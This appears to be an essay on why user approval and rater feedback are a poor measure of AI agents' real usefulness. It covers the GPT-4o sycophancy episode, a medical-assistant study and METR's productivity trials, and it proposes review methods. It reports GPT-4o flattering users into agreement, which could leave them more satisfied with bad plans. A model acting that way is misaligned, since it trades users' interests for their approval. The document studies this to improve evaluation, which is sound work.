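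In an earlier post, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed paying too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. One pleasant reply may deserve a thumbs-up, but months of constant agreement could worsen someone's judgment about their own life.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to giving more weight to hands-on testing. For some releases, it planned an extra phase in which volunteers would try the model first.

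Giving testers more influence seems sensible, but this case doesn't show how much they should have. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If that happened with half of all updates, a vague warning would be weak evidence of a problem. A better response to such a warning would be to find out what the testers had noticed, write a test for it and delay the release until the results were available.

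### Correct medical advice that didn't reach the user

People can also fail to benefit from a model that can produce the right answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in medical situations. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice.

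Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a web search. Each group gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. This table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage:

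| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's messages to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Some of the loss happened because participants didn't tell the model enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers reviewed, participants began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those they added more later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

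The second loss came when participants had to decide which suggestions to accept. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. They were therefore hardly better at picking out relevant conditions than if they had chosen at random from the models' suggestions.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using a model. If a third of the answers from people with a model included a relevant condition, the control group's rate would be about 47%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action. Participants chose it about 43% of the time overall, while the models alone averaged 56.3%.

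Offline tests didn't predict these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions for which participants using them scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated patients, who named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Across scenarios, the simulated patients' scores for naming conditions were essentially unrelated to the human participants' scores.

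The participants were imagining symptoms, which may have made them less careful than someone in pain, or less able to answer the model's questions. The three models are also more than two years old. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but a higher exam score wouldn't show that they are. Still, the study shows that a model's accuracy when tested alone can be a very poor guide to what people achieve with it.

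### Developers who felt faster

People may also misjudge whether an AI tool has helped them, even in work they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

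The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had shortened them by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI than without it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The measured times were the developers' own reports for each task, so even people who had recorded the times could misjudge the overall effect. This could happen because each developer did a task only once, either with AI or without it, and had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. A live evaluator who reports that an agent saved time has to make the same guess.

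The slowdown itself is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report these results:

| | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, ten developers from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
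| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their times hard to measure. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged people from taking part.

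An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), fits this explanation. It estimated a 6% speed-up overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers kept more tasks like these out of the trial, the overall estimate would be too low. The first trial may have had a milder version of the problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant wrote that he had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

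People still report much larger gains than the trials have measured. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speed-up of 3 times. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, people gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed can increase more than value because people might use AI for less valuable work, such as building a data dashboard ten times faster when they wouldn't have built it otherwise. The survey and the trials covered different people, tools and tasks, so the difference between their results doesn't measure how much people exaggerate. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

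METR's later comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 gave everyone the same task, which avoided task selection, but it had no group working without AI.

An agent that helps one person may create work for someone else. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive, but that the firms' software output didn't rise to match. When programmers used agents, their colleagues took longer to review code, wrote more comments and asked for revisions more often. A programmer's rating of the agent may not reflect this extra work.

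Neither the medical study nor METR's trials isolate the effect of feedback training. Both compared people who had AI with people who didn't, and feedback was only one part of the models' training. Wen and colleagues did compare models before and after feedback training, but they measured raters' verdicts, not whether anyone was better off.

### When satisfaction is the goal

One objection is that for many requests, the person's satisfaction is the only thing to measure. If someone asks for a funnier birthday message and laughs at the result, the message has succeeded even if an expert says it isn't funny.

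That is right for some tasks. A person's verdict is close to the truth when they can see the whole result, care mainly about how it seems to them and won't learn anything later that would change their mind. Most Playhouse requests come close to this:

| Request | What the person can judge straight away | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Put a cup near me | Whether the right cup is in a convenient place | Very little |
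| Write a bedtime story | Whether they and their child enjoy it | Very little |
| Summarise a long report | Whether the summary is clear | Missing or invented facts |
| Write a program | Whether it works on a few examples | Failures on other inputs |
| Tell me what to do about a headache | Whether the advice is clear and reassuring | A dangerous illness |

For the last three, satisfaction is still worth measuring, since people won't use a program or follow advice they can't understand. But it can't replace checking whether the answer is correct.

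Even on matters of taste, a verdict may not reflect a firm preference. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which people compared pieces of unfamiliar text and researchers secretly swapped some of their choices. People failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that ratings range from genuine preferences to answers from people who have no real opinion. In their analysis, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

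These findings mostly weaken the case for treating raters' choices as preferences. Someone paid to compare two texts may not care much about either, but a setter who asks for a cup would probably notice if she got a lamp. The reply is therefore strongest when the person wanted something specific before the agent acted, and weaker when the agent's answer helps form the person's opinion, as it can when someone asks whether to leave a job. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o could make people more satisfied with a bad plan, in which case their approval would come partly from its sycophancy.

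### Ways to check the verdict

The most direct remedy is to measure the outcome wherever a program or a record can verify it. For code, this means running a full set of tests that weren't used in training. For a refund, it means checking whether the money arrived. Success checks can contain errors too, as τ-bench's did, so people should review cases where the check and the user disagree.

Some outcomes only become clear later, so an agent developer could ask the woman with the mortgage for her verdict at the end of the session and again after a month, when she has seen the actual payments. The delay helps only if people learn something in the meantime. The software developers in METR's study gave their estimates after the whole study and were still wrong, because they never found out how long their tasks would have taken without AI. Some people also don't answer follow-up surveys, so agent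 developers should compare response rates between agents.

When neither a program nor time will settle the matter, experts can review a sample of sessions. The sample should include sessions that users rejected as well as those they approved. Here is an invented example in which experts review 200 of each for an agent before and after feedback training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that users approved | 70% | 80% |
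| Correct, among approved sessions | 172 of 200 (86%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Correct, among rejected sessions | 20 of 200 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Estimated share of all sessions that were correct | 63.2% | 62.0% |

The last row is an average of the groups, weighted by their share of sessions. For example, the figure after training is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 10% = 62%. Approval rose by 10 points, but correctness does not seem to have risen. The 95% margin of error on the change in correctness is about 6 points, so 800 reviews are enough to rule out a 10-point improvement but not a small one.

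The experts shouldn't know which agent they are reviewing or what the user thought of it. Several of them should review some of the same sessions, because experts disagree too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a mental health paper, cites a review that found most major papers on feedback training report no statistics on agreement between raters.

Developers can also make the original verdicts more accurate by giving raters more time and better tools. In the 2024 reading task, raters had three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which takes about a quarter of an hour to read, so most could only skim it or search for the model's quotations. More time would probably have helped there. It might have helped less with programming, where raters could already run tests but wrote too few to expose the faults. A tool that suggested unusual inputs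 would address that problem more directly. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers have developed AI assistants to help people check answers, but have seldom tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

Evaluators who have an hour, a set of tests and an expert's notes give better evidence of correctness but worse evidence of what the agent is like to use, because they no longer resemble ordinary users. To measure both, a developer can have ordinary users talk to the agent and give their own verdicts, then pass a random sample of the conversations to people with the time and tools to check the results.
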